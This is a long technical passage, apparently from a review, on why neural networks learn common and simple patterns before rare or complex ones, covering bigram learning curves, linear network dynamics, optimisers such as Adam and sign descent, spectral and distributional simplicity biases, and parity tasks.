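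*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the result to a network with a hidden layer. Each input combines a signal that reveals the true class with random noise that differs between examples. At the end of the first stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. By the end of the second stage, it has fitted a fixed share of the wrong labels, and test accuracy has fallen. However, the test inputs in this proof reuse noise from the training inputs, so the fall in accuracy is partly due to the set-up.

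The proof also requires the signal to be strong enough for the size of the dataset. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a case with a much weaker signal, in which the training procedure randomly flips labels. In that case, the network learns the signal and memorises the noise simultaneously, both at exponential rates, and memorisation soon dominates its output. A network learns a shared pattern first when the pattern's small contributions add up to more than individual examples contribute on their own, and a very faint pattern may not reach that level.

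### An exact learning curve for word pairs

These results concern labels that are right or wrong. To study language, we need a model in which patterns can also be common or rare, and predictable or unpredictable. Kunstner and Bach analyse a linear bigram model that is simple enough to solve exactly. It has one weight, Wᵢⱼ, for each context i (here a single previous word) and each possible next word j, and this weight is also its prediction. The target is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and target, summed over words and averaged over examples.

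Write p(i) for the frequency of context i and p(j|i) for the share of its occurrences that word j follows. The slope of the loss for one weight is then

p(i) (Wᵢⱼ − p(j|i))

The best value for the weight is p(j|i), and each step of size η multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηp(i). If all weights start at zero, the gap after t steps is p(j|i)(1 − ηp(i))ᵗ. Squaring the gaps, adding them up and weighting by the frequency of the context gives

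excess loss from context i = ½ · p(i) · (1 − ηp(i))²ᵗ · Σⱼ p(j|i)²

The number of steps appears only in the middle factor, so in this model the speed at which the excess loss falls depends only on the context's frequency. The sum at the end is the probability that two randomly chosen occurrences of the context have the same continuation, which measures how predictable the context is. The sum is 1 for a deterministic context and 1/16 for one with sixteen equally likely continuations. The more predictable the context, the more excess loss there is to remove. The network learns an unpredictable context as fast as a predictable one of the same frequency, but the loss has so little room to fall that the network can look as if it is learning nothing.

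The formula also covers memorisation if the contexts are whole passages instead of single words. A passage that occurs once in a million training examples has a frequency of one in a million and exactly one continuation in the training data. Memorising it means learning a deterministic pattern with the lowest possible frequency, so gradient descent learns it last.

A larger step size η doesn't solve the problem of rare contexts. If η exceeds 2/p(i) for the most common context, that context's weights overshoot by more at every step and training breaks down. The most common word therefore limits the step size for all the others. By Zipf's law, the kth most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. The hundredth word is about a hundred times rarer than the first, so it needs about a hundred times as many steps.

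Rare words also matter collectively, because under Zipf's law the words ranked 10 to 100 make up about as much of a text as those ranked 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. Learning each successive group therefore cuts the excess loss by about the same amount but takes about ten times as many steps. Kunstner and Bach prove that the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows like d^(1−ε), where d is the size of the vocabulary. For 32,000 words, their formula gives about 90 steps to remove half of the excess loss and about 5,700 to remove nine-tenths. These figures are rough because the formula describes the limit of a very large vocabulary. On word-pair statistics from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the actual curves were close to the predicted ones.

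Kunstner and Bach get this result by assuming that the continuations of every context also follow Zipf's law. This makes all contexts equally predictable, so the scaling result is only about the effect of frequency.

### A second layer makes predictability matter for speed

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks with two layers of weights. Stacking two linear layers doesn't let a network compute anything that one layer can't, but it changes how the network learns. In the simplest case, an input reaches an output through two weights, a and b, and their product has to reach a target s. Gradient descent with small steps then follows

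τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is the inverse of the step size. Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight. If both start close to zero, almost nothing happens for a while. Then growth in each speeds up growth in the other, and the product rises steeply before levelling off at s. The learning curve is S-shaped, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. Chatterjee and Zielinski found the same effect when they added a layer to their six-input example. The shared weight no longer grew just four times as fast as the private ones: its lead widened exponentially.

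In a full network, the targets s are the singular values of the correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition breaks these correlations into separate patterns, each linking a group of inputs to a group of outputs, and the singular value is the strength of the link. In an example from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as "can move", "can fly" and "has bark". The split between animals and plants has a larger singular value than the split between birds and fish because it accounts for more of the data, so a two-layer network learns it first. For a time, the network separates the salmon from the plants but not from the canary, and its output for "salmon can fly" rises before falling back.

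A one-layer network trained on the same data learns all these distinctions at about the same time. This seems to conflict with the bigram model, which has one layer and learns frequent contexts much faster. The explanation is that Saxe and colleagues assume inputs that are uncorrelated and equally common, which words are not. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, give formulas that also cover some unequal inputs. These formulas apply to word contexts if no two contexts share a continuation. Each context is then a separate pattern, with singular value

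s(i) = p(i) · √(Σⱼ p(j|i)²)

In the one-layer model, predictability affected only the amount of loss, but with two layers it also affects the speed of learning. The table illustrates this with calculations for three invented contexts, not experimental results. It shows how long the weights take, in units of τ, to get halfway to their final values if the product of the two layers starts at 0.001 and the one-layer model starts at zero.

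| Context | Frequency | Continuations | Removable loss | Singular value | Half-learning time, one layer | Half-learning time, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 17 |
| B | 0.20 | 16, equally likely | 0.006 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 55 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 14 | 69 |

With one layer, A and B take exactly the same time, and C, which is a quarter as common, takes four times as long. With two layers, B takes more than three times as long as A, although they are equally common. B's continuations are spread over sixteen words, which reduces its singular value as much as making its context a quarter as common would. B still finishes a little before C because it grows from the same starting value to a smaller final one. The two-layer times are longer overall mainly because the weights start so small, so times are best compared within a column, not between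 columns.

Real contexts do share continuations, which helps a two-layer network learn them faster. If k equally common contexts have identical continuations, the decomposition merges them into one pattern whose singular value is √k times that of a single context. The network therefore learns sixteen equally rare contexts with identical continuations about as quickly as a single context four times as common as each of them. The one-layer bigram model doesn't benefit because it has separate weights for each context. In a network with hidden layers, how quickly a context is learned thus depends partly on the combined frequency of similar contexts.

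### The average comes first

Early in training, networks fit the most widely shared pattern, which applies to every example. Rubruck and colleagues found that the networks' output in this phase is nearly the same whatever the input and is close to the average target. They call this the optimal constant solution, because it is the best a network can do without using its input. For a model that predicts the next token, this solution is the overall frequency of each token, so the model would give "the" a high probability everywhere, even straight after another "the".

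Most networks have bias terms, adjustable constants that the network adds regardless of the input. A bias works like the weight on an extra input that is always 1, so every example contributes to its gradient. Rubruck and colleagues proved that, in linear networks with bias terms and sufficiently symmetrical data, the constant pattern has the largest singular value, so the network learns it first even if the biases start at zero.

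Convolutional networks without bias terms also moved towards the average target first when Rubruck and colleagues trained them on handwritten digits. Images of different digits have a lot in common, such as ink near the centre, and this shared part can act as a bias. To test this explanation, the researchers put each kind of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that different kinds no longer shared any inked pixels. The networks then no longer moved towards the average target first. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the digits and the targets were unchanged.

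People who learned a similar task over three days made the same kind of errors early on, but the experiment could not show whether the cause was the same. Language models trained on random strings also make informed guesses at first.

### Adam weakens the effect of frequency

Most language models are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so parameters with small gradients, such as those for rare words, take larger steps than they otherwise would. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the language model GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text, using both Adam and ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches. They grouped the tokens to be predicted by how frequent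 they were, with each of the ten groups making up about a tenth of the data. The loss fell in every group with Adam, but hardly fell on the rarest tokens with SGD.

The same cause operates outside language. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 rare classes to MNIST by putting barcodes in the corners of copied digits, with five images per class. Gradient descent made almost no progress on these classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. But when they constructed inputs with almost nothing in common, gradient descent fitted rare and frequent classes equally fast. A label's frequency helps only if the inputs with that label also have something in common, as the gradient-adding argument implies.

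Adam is hard to analyse, so theorists often replace it with sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient:

w ← w − η · sign(∇L(w))

In the bigram model, every weight then approaches its best value at a constant speed, however rare its context is. The weight for word j after context i takes about p(j|i)/η steps. Contexts A and C from the table therefore finish together, even though one is four times as frequent as the other. B finishes in a sixteenth of the time, because each of its weights only has to reach 1/16. The rule that predictable contexts are learned no later than less predictable ones can therefore fail under a different optimiser.

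Sign descent keeps stepping back and forth across the best value once it gets close. Even so, Kunstner and Bach show that the number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size, if the step size suits the length of training. With 32,000 words, their formula gives similar numbers of steps for removing half of the excess loss, about 70 for sign descent and 90 for gradient descent. Removing nine-tenths takes about 210 steps with sign descent and about 5,700 with gradient descent, which fits the common words well but is slower on the rest.

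In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025) simplified a one-layer transformer trained on newspaper text in stages to see how much of the model this difference requires. First they trained only its output layer, then they removed attention (the part that combines information from different positions), and finally they gave every token the same representation. The last version could learn only the overall frequency of each token, yet sign descent still did better than gradient descent. They proved a similar gap for this version with the cross-entropy loss that language models use. They also point out that existing theory doesn't explain why Adam does better, so results for sign descent carry over to Adam only by analogy.

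Ignoring the size of the gradient can also make a model underestimate rare tokens. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) considers sign descent with small batches. When a token is absent from a batch, the update lowers its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Under SGD this decrease gets smaller as the token's probability falls, but under sign descent it stays the same size. If a token occurs in 1% of batches, its logit falls by at least 0.98η per step on average, where η is the learning rate. Part of this fall is common to all tokens and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the rest makes the probabilities of rare tokens too low.

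Frequency may not fully explain Adam's advantage either. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) links the gap to Adam's ability to use large effective learning rates. It also finds that gradients for rare tokens tend to be small. Together, these results suggest that frequency should predict learning time less well in models trained with Adam than the formulas for gradient descent imply, but how well it does so in practice has to be measured on real text.

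### What squared loss and linear models leave out

The exact formulas for the bigram and two-layer models depend on squared loss. Kunstner and Bach say it is not obvious how to extend their analysis to cross-entropy, but a single context with equally likely continuations is simple enough to work out. In a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy starting from equal probabilities, halving the excess loss takes about 18 time units for context A, 70 for C and 180 for B.

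With cross-entropy, predictability affects learning speed even without a second layer. B, which tied with A as the fastest under squared loss, is now learned last, because the push on each logit is proportional to how often the context and continuation occur together. A's push goes entirely to one logit, while B's is split among sixteen, each of which must still rise a long way. This calculation is closer to how language models learn than the squared-loss version, and it more strongly supports the claim that predictable patterns come first. It still assumes gradient descent and contexts that have nothing in common.

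Late in training, the cross-entropy loss on a deterministic context keeps falling, but ever more slowly, because the model can reach a probability of 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit. With squared loss, the weights for such a context settle at a fixed value instead.

The two-layer results also assume linear networks, small starting weights, and patterns that don't interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues found in 2013 that a network with a nonlinear hidden layer followed similar curves on one task, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

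The largest omission in these simple models is the variety of patterns a network can learn. A bigram model stores each continuation as an entry in a table, so one deterministic context is as easy to learn as any other of the same frequency. A linear network adds up the contributions of its inputs, so it can't represent many patterns in which the meaning of one input depends on another. Neither model can represent the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), which can't be predicted from any single bit. Even when every example follows a rule like this, the examples may give gradient descent almost no signal to accumulate.

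## Ways of measuring simplicity, and the order of learning each one finds

Unlike the word-pair model, real networks can represent very different kinds of rules, and gradient descent finds some far more easily than others. Predicting the order of learning therefore also requires a measure of how simple a rule is. Researchers use several measures and have not settled on one.

### Closeness to a linear classifier

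A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class by whether the total exceeds a threshold. On a chart of mangoes by colour and softness, the boundary between classes is a straight line. The classifier can separate green, hard mangoes from ripe ones, but it can't separate good mangoes from bad ones that lie on both sides of them.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Comparing accuracies isn't enough, because two classifiers can each be right 80% of the time on different examples. They used mutual information instead. I(F; Y) is the number of bits by which the network's prediction F reduces uncertainty about the label Y. I(F; Y | L) is the number of bits it still removes for someone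 who already has the linear classifier's prediction L. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Suppose two labels are equally common and both classifiers are right 80% of the time. The network's prediction gives 0.28 bits of information about the label. μ equals all of that if the two classifiers always agree, but only about 0.10 bits, roughly a third of it, if they make their mistakes independently.

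In one experiment, convolutional networks learned to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. By the time a network performed as well as the best linear classifier, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of its success, compared with 31% for a hypothetical classifier of the same accuracy with random errors. The network then added to this early solution without discarding it. The linear part levelled off but did not shrink, even once the network had fitted every training example.

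The 80% figure is somewhat inflated because many linear classifiers do about equally well on this task, and Nakkiran and colleagues searched for the one that best matched the network. They also claim only that the network's predictions mostly agree with those of a linear classifier, not that its decision boundary is a straight line.

To look beyond linear classifiers, the researchers compared an 18-layer ResNet with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. During training, the part of the ResNet's success that the two-layer network accounted for levelled off first, followed by the parts for the four-layer and six-layer networks, although the later stages were less distinct. The researchers say the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting parameters.

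### Slow waves before fast ones

Sine waves of different speeds can add up to almost any function. Slow waves rise and fall gradually as the input changes, and fast ones do so over short distances. Networks tend to learn the slow waves first, which is called spectral bias. The literature calls the waves low-frequency and high-frequency, but frequency here doesn't refer to how often a pattern occurs in the data. Slow waves can mostly represent a broad region of good mangoes. Fitting one mislabelled mango in the middle of it requires a sharp change in the output, and therefore fast waves.

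Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten waves from 200 points:

λ(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ)

Here z runs from 0 to 1, kᵢ is the number of cycles (5, 10 and so on up to 50), Aᵢ is the height of the wave and φᵢ shifts it sideways. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the heights increased from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Under squared loss, a wave's share of the initial loss is proportional to the square of its height, so the fastest wave accounted for a hundred times as much loss as the slowest. A two-layer linear network learns stronger patterns first, so if only strength mattered, the network would have learned the fast waves first.

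They also trained a network to distinguish two MNIST digits after adding a wave to the targets. A low-frequency wave harmed performance on validation images, but a high-frequency one barely affected the best performance because the network learned the digits first and fitted the wave later. Random labels contain waves of every frequency, including high ones, so spectral bias may be part of the reason networks fit wrong labels late.

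The order also depends on where the inputs lie. Rahaman and colleagues placed training points along a flower-shaped curve in a plane and added petals while keeping the target along the curve the same. More petals made the fast waves easier to learn. The network's inputs are positions in the plane, and because the curve swings in and out with each petal, a target that changes quickly along the curve can change slowly across the plane.

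In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that the error of a very wide network splits into components that each shrink at their own rate. The rate depends on the component's eigenvalue under the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Components with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, smoother components are easier to learn.

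*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) notes that "spectral bias" can also mean learning the components with the largest eigenvalues first, whether or not they resemble waves. This broader definition covers more cases, but the eigenvalues are the learning speeds, so it predicts little until someone works out which patterns have large eigenvalues on a given dataset.

Spectral bias also appears in ordinary image classifiers. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A smoother function is not always better, since changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that varied faster overall, though more slowly near the examples of each class.

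### Means and covariances before finer structure

Another approach measures the simplicity of the information a network uses, not of the function it computes. The mean of a class of images gives the average value of each pixel. Covariances describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

Suppose images have two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), which always match in one class and always differ in the other. Every pixel averages 0.5 in both classes, so the means can't distinguish the classes, but the covariance is +0.25 in the first class and −0.25 in the second. If the images instead have three pixels and are classified by whether the number of white pixels is odd or even, the means and covariances are the same in both classes, and only a third-order statistic separates them.

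In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that classifiers use low-order statistics first and higher-order ones later, which they call the distributional simplicity bias. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, then measured each trained network's accuracy on real images. For the crudest imitation, they drew each class's images from a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve) with that class's mean and covariances. The network trained on these images was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. For the other two imitations, which were more realistic and came from two kinds of generative model, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

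A network pretrained on ImageNet learned in the same order, so random starting weights are not the cause. The first step of this sequence is easier to interpret than the later ones because a Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its means and covariances. Any distribution with third-order structure also has higher-order structure, so the better imitations differ from one another in many ways at once.

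Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them throughout training on artificial ones. Some of the artificial images kept only the low-order statistics. The researchers drew these from the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random distribution with the chosen statistics. For given means and covariances, this is again a Gaussian. To preserve little beyond the means, they drew each pixel separately from the values it takes in images of the same class. CIFAR-10 images generated from means and covariances look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs.

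They made other test images by editing real ones. To give pictures of trucks the low-order statistics of birds, they changed each picture x to

A(x − m_truck) + m_bird

where m_truck and m_bird are the two class means and the matrix A converts the truck covariances into the bird covariances. Among all edits that achieve this, they used the one that changes the pictures least on average. A network that relies on means and covariances should call the result a bird, while one that relies on finer structure should still call it a truck. After about 1,000 steps, a network called ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of such edited images to the new class. If the edits had made no difference, the figure would have been well below the 10% expected from guessing.

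The main evidence is that loss on the artificial images fell early in training and then rose. The fall shows that means and covariances were enough for much of what the network was doing at that stage, but a network learning statistics of every order at once could also produce it. Because the loss later rose, the network must have come to depend on something the artificial images lack, although the curve does not identify what. Accuracy on images with independent pixels also peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images with the right covariances. The effect was weak on MNIST, probably because means and covariances are enough to draw a recognisable digit.

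### The same test with text

Belrose and colleagues extended the test to language models using n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. They proved that n-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of these image statistics, with single-token frequencies corresponding to means and token-pair frequencies to covariances. To generate text that matches only the pair frequencies, they drew each token according to how often it followed the previous one in the training data. The resulting text is plausible from one token to the next but has no meaning.

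They tested Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public records of their training. The loss reached its low point first on single-token text and then on pair text, both between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000. The timing matters more than the loss values here, because the lowest possible loss is 2.89 bits per byte for single-token text and 2.04 for pair text.

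Unlike in image classifiers, the losses later fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model had the same loss at every position in the text. Later in training, its loss was lower at later positions, as expected if the model was inferring the token statistics from the preceding text. The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence is only correlational. The loss did not rise on text matching three- or four-token frequencies, though it plateaued in the three-token case, so the evidence for a sequence of stages is strongest for single tokens and pairs.

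Models keep relying partly on the simplest statistics. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), they still give too much probability to words that are common overall, even after they become sensitive to longer sequences.

### Diffusion models learn in the same order

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, which lets it generate new images from pure noise. It needs no class labels, so it can be used to test whether the bias depends on classification. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariances. Then it became better on the real images. The same happened with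 a dataset of celebrity faces.

They explain the order with a simplified model in which every example contains two hidden patterns. One is a direction with unusually large variance, which pairwise statistics reveal. The other is a direction with ordinary variance but an unusual distribution, which only fourth-order statistics reveal. Let α be the overlap between the network's weights and a pattern, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Early in training, each step adds to the overlap an amount proportional to

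α^(k−1)

where k is 2 for the pairwise pattern and 4 for the fourth-order one. With 10,000 input dimensions, random starting weights have an overlap of about 0.01 with any given direction. The push is then proportional to 0.01 for the first pattern and to 0.000001 for the second. As a result, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions for the pairwise pattern, and at least with its cube for the fourth-order one.

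However, if the two patterns tend to occur together in a suitable way, learning the first helps the network find the second, and the number of examples needed for the second also grows only in proportion to the dimension. The proofs cover a very small network whose weights are kept at a fixed overall length. Without that constraint, training can get stuck near a useless solution.

### Short descriptions and random networks

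A function can also count as simple if it has a short description. Seven yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination, specifies a function completely. A string of all zeros has a short description, but a typical string of coin flips has none much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description for every string, so researchers estimate it, often with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that repeat themselves and is related to file compression.

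Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, generated up to ten billion networks of this kind with random parameters and recorded which function each one computed. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, it would be extraordinary for even two of the networks to compute the same one. In fact some functions came up again and again, and all the common ones had low complexity. The results fit a theoretical upper limit:

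P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability of function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants. Each additional unit of complexity lowers the upper limit on P(f) by the same factor, so a complex function can't be common. A simple function can still be rare, because its probability can fall well below the limit.

These networks had not been trained, so the result shows which functions random parameters tend to produce, not the order in which networks learn them. To apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that, among the functions that fit the data, training finds each in roughly the same proportion as random parameters would. Results from two training methods supported this assumption in the seven-input network, but plain stochastic gradient descent failed to fit the data there.

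Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, give reason for caution about that assumption. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, varying the size of its random starting weights. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, networks that fitted at least 99.5% of the training labels had test accuracies from 85.0% to 58.6%, depending on the size of those weights. With Adam the range was about four percentage points, and with well-tuned gradient descent it disappeared. How much of a network's initial state survives therefore depends on the whole training procedure. The comparison doesn't measure simplicity directly, and it could miss a surviving preference that is common to all the starting sizes.

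### A case where two measures disagree

Refinetti and colleagues analysed a single artificial neuron that separates points in two rectangular patches, one for each class. A single neuron is a linear classifier, so its boundary stays a straight line throughout training, but the direction of the line changes in a definite order. At first the direction depends only on the centres of the two patches. The line then turns to account for the covariances, which describe how widely the points spread in each direction. Finally, higher-order statistics turn it further, until it separates the patches perfectly.

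The neuron stays equally simple throughout training by the linear-classifier measure, but it becomes steadily more complex when measured by the order of the statistics it uses. The first measure describes the function itself, and the second describes the information it uses from the data, so evidence that networks become more complex by one measure is not automatically evidence that they do by the other.

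### Simple patterns or common ones?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that spectral bias and the distributional simplicity bias are not versions of each other, and ask whether something else underlies both. One possibility they raise but do not test is that networks are biased towards patterns that are over-represented in the training data. Patterns with slow waves and simple statistics may happen to be over-represented, either because they are common in nature or because of how people collect data.

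Much of the evidence fits this suggestion. Averaging gradients favours widely shared patterns, whether or not they are simple. Natural images contain a lot of slow variation, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that this affects measured spectral bias. In text, every context provides data on a token's overall frequency, but only one provides data on each pair statistic. The results for CIFAR-10 and Pythia therefore can't show whether the networks learned patterns in order of simplicity or frequency.

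Separating the effects of frequency and simplicity requires experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed. The word-pair model varies only frequency, since all its deterministic contexts are equally simple, and gradient descent learns the common ones first. The ten-wave experiment varies simplicity but not how often each pattern appears, since every training point contains all ten waves. The network learned the slow waves first, even though the fast ones were larger. In the theory of diffusion models, both hidden patterns are also present in every example, and the network needs far fewer examples to find the pairwise one.

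Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The eight kinds of bug differed in wings, body pattern and antennae. Six kinds followed a rule based on one feature, for example that round wings mean good. The other two, for example those with both stripes and long antennae, were exceptions to the rule. The researchers also trained a separate small network on each participant's exact sequence of trials.

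When rule-following bugs and exceptions were mixed evenly throughout, people classified 44% of the exceptions correctly in the first block of trials, worse than guessing. All 63 networks trained on these sequences also fell below chance on exceptions. The networks typically passed 60% accuracy after 48 trials on rule-following bugs and after 144 trials on exceptions.

People and networks both started with the one-feature rule, the simplest of four rules that are each right for six of the eight bugs (75%). A preference for the common pattern alone doesn't explain this, because the four rules are right equally often. The other three are "good if it has round wings or stripes, but not both", the same rule with long antennae in place of stripes, and "good if it has an even number of the three traits". All three give the right answer for both exceptions and make their mistakes on other bugs, so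 accuracy on the exceptions could fall below chance only if learners favoured the one-feature rule.

These results count against frequency as the whole explanation, but they come from small, artificial tasks. They also suggest that how common a pattern is depends on the network learning it. A slow wave and a fast wave can both be present at every point. But fitting the slow wave requires similar parameter changes at neighbouring points, so their gradients add up, while fitting the fast wave often requires opposite changes, which largely cancel.

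Total frequency also doesn't capture when examples appear. Rubruck and colleagues showed some participants no exceptions at first and then raised the share of exceptions to half. They did the reverse for others. Everyone saw each kind of bug equally often overall. The table gives the share of participants who followed both the rule and its exceptions in the final test.

| Exceptions during training | People | Networks |
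|---|---|---|
| Increasingly common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant share | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Increasingly rare | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The networks resemble the people partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise level to match human accuracy. Recent experience explains some of the differences. When every network received a final block with the usual mixture, those that had seen exceptions early no longer did worse on exceptions than networks trained on a constant mixture, but those that had started with the rule still did better on them.

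If frequency and simplicity both affect how fast a network learns a feature, showing it a harder feature more often should partly make up for the difficulty. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) uses this idea in a training method for language models. The method first trains a small model for about a third of a pass through the data and records the loss on each example. Examples with a low or steadily falling loss probably contain an easy feature. The method then repeats or rephrases the remaining examples in the main model's training data, so that their harder features occur more often and the model learns easy and hard features at more similar speeds.

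## Deterministic rules that are learned late or not at all

Gradient descent may fail to learn a rule even when that rule determines every answer in the dataset. The standard example is parity.

### Why parity gives gradient descent so little to work with

In a k-parity task, each input is a string of d bits, and only k of them matter. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. The training data includes the strings and their answers, but not which bits matter.

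In one parity task on four-bit strings, only the first and third bits matter. The answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so 1001 gives 1 and 1011 gives 0. Half the strings that begin with 1 have the answer 1, as do half of those that begin with 0, so the first bit alone doesn't help a learner predict the answer. Adding the second and fourth bits doesn't help either, because each combination of these three bits occurs in two strings with opposite answers. The same holds for longer parities. Flipping any relevant bit reverses the answer, so both answers remain equally likely if even one relevant bit is missing.

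As a result, the gradients from different examples mostly cancel. For example, strings that begin with 1 raise the weight on the first bit as often as they lower it. A hidden layer can respond to combinations of bits, which gives a little signal about the right one, but this signal shrinks quickly as k grows.

The examples contain enough information to identify the rule. If 11 of 22 bits matter, there are 705,432 possible sets of bits, and each example rules out about half of those that remain. Thirty examples are almost always enough, and a computer can then find the right set by solving linear equations.

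*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) traces the difficulty neural networks have with learning parities to a 1998 result by Kearns. Kearns studied algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data, such as how often the third bit matches the answer. To learn the hardest parities, any such algorithm needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the length of the parity. Gradient descent is nearly such an algorithm, because each update is a limited-precision average of gradients. The difficulty depends on the inputs being evenly distributed, because if some bits are ones more often than zeros, smaller groups of bits can carry some information about the answer.

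### More examples can slow a Transformer down

Paren used parities to separate how reliable a pattern is from how hard it is to find. Predictivity is the share of examples in which a pattern gives the right label, so a noisy parity with a predictivity of 0.8 is right for 80% of examples. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the pattern. There is no agreed formula for availability, so Paren varied it by changing the length of the string, with half of the bits relevant. Longer strings made the parity less available.

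The experiments compared a three-layer perceptron (MLP) with a small GPT-style Transformer. With 10,000 training steps and no noise, more data helped the MLP, which reliably learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples and 22-bit parities from 80,000. The Transformer behaved differently. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on training strings and then on new ones. In the last two columns, the number of steps grows with the dataset, so each string appears about 320 times.

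| Training examples | 18 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, steps scaled | 22 bits, steps scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99 / 54 | 82 / 49 | 83 / 50 |
| 8,000 | 89 / 76 | 87 / 71 | 82 / 51 |
| 24,000 | 59 / 55 | 79 / 61 | 90 / 60 |
| 80,000 | 51 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 88 / 60 |
| 240,000 | – | 100 / 100 | 77 / 70 |
| New strings at every step | 50 / 50 | – | – |

In 10,000 training steps, the Transformer memorised 2,400 strings without learning the 18-bit parity. Given 80,000 strings, it neither memorised them nor learned the parity. When every string was new, its accuracy was still at chance on 12-bit parities, although it could learn 16-bit parities from 8,000 repeated strings. Longer training removed much of the disadvantage of having more distinct strings, and 80,000 were then enough for the model to learn the 18-bit parity perfectly.

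Paren still finds a slowdown at 22 bits, where training accuracy was lower with 240,000 strings than with 24,000, even though the larger dataset was given ten times as many steps. This is weak evidence, because accuracy on new strings was higher with the larger dataset, and the 24,000 strings may have been easier to memorise. Each figure is also an average over at least five runs, so 70% could mean that two runs in five learned the parity and the other three guessed.

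In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why repetition helps. They trained a two-layer MLP on parities of 6 out of 20 bits, using the whole dataset for every update. Learning took 1,500 steps with 16,384 strings. With all 1,048,576 possible strings, it took more than 2,000 steps and roughly a hundred times as much computation. In a small sample, some bits match the answer slightly more than half the time by chance. These accidental correlations make the second layer's weights grow faster, which strengthens the gradient reaching the first layer, where the network has to pick out the relevant bits. In support of this, they found that starting with a small dataset of random labels sped up learning about as much as starting with real ones. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers also removed much of the gap.

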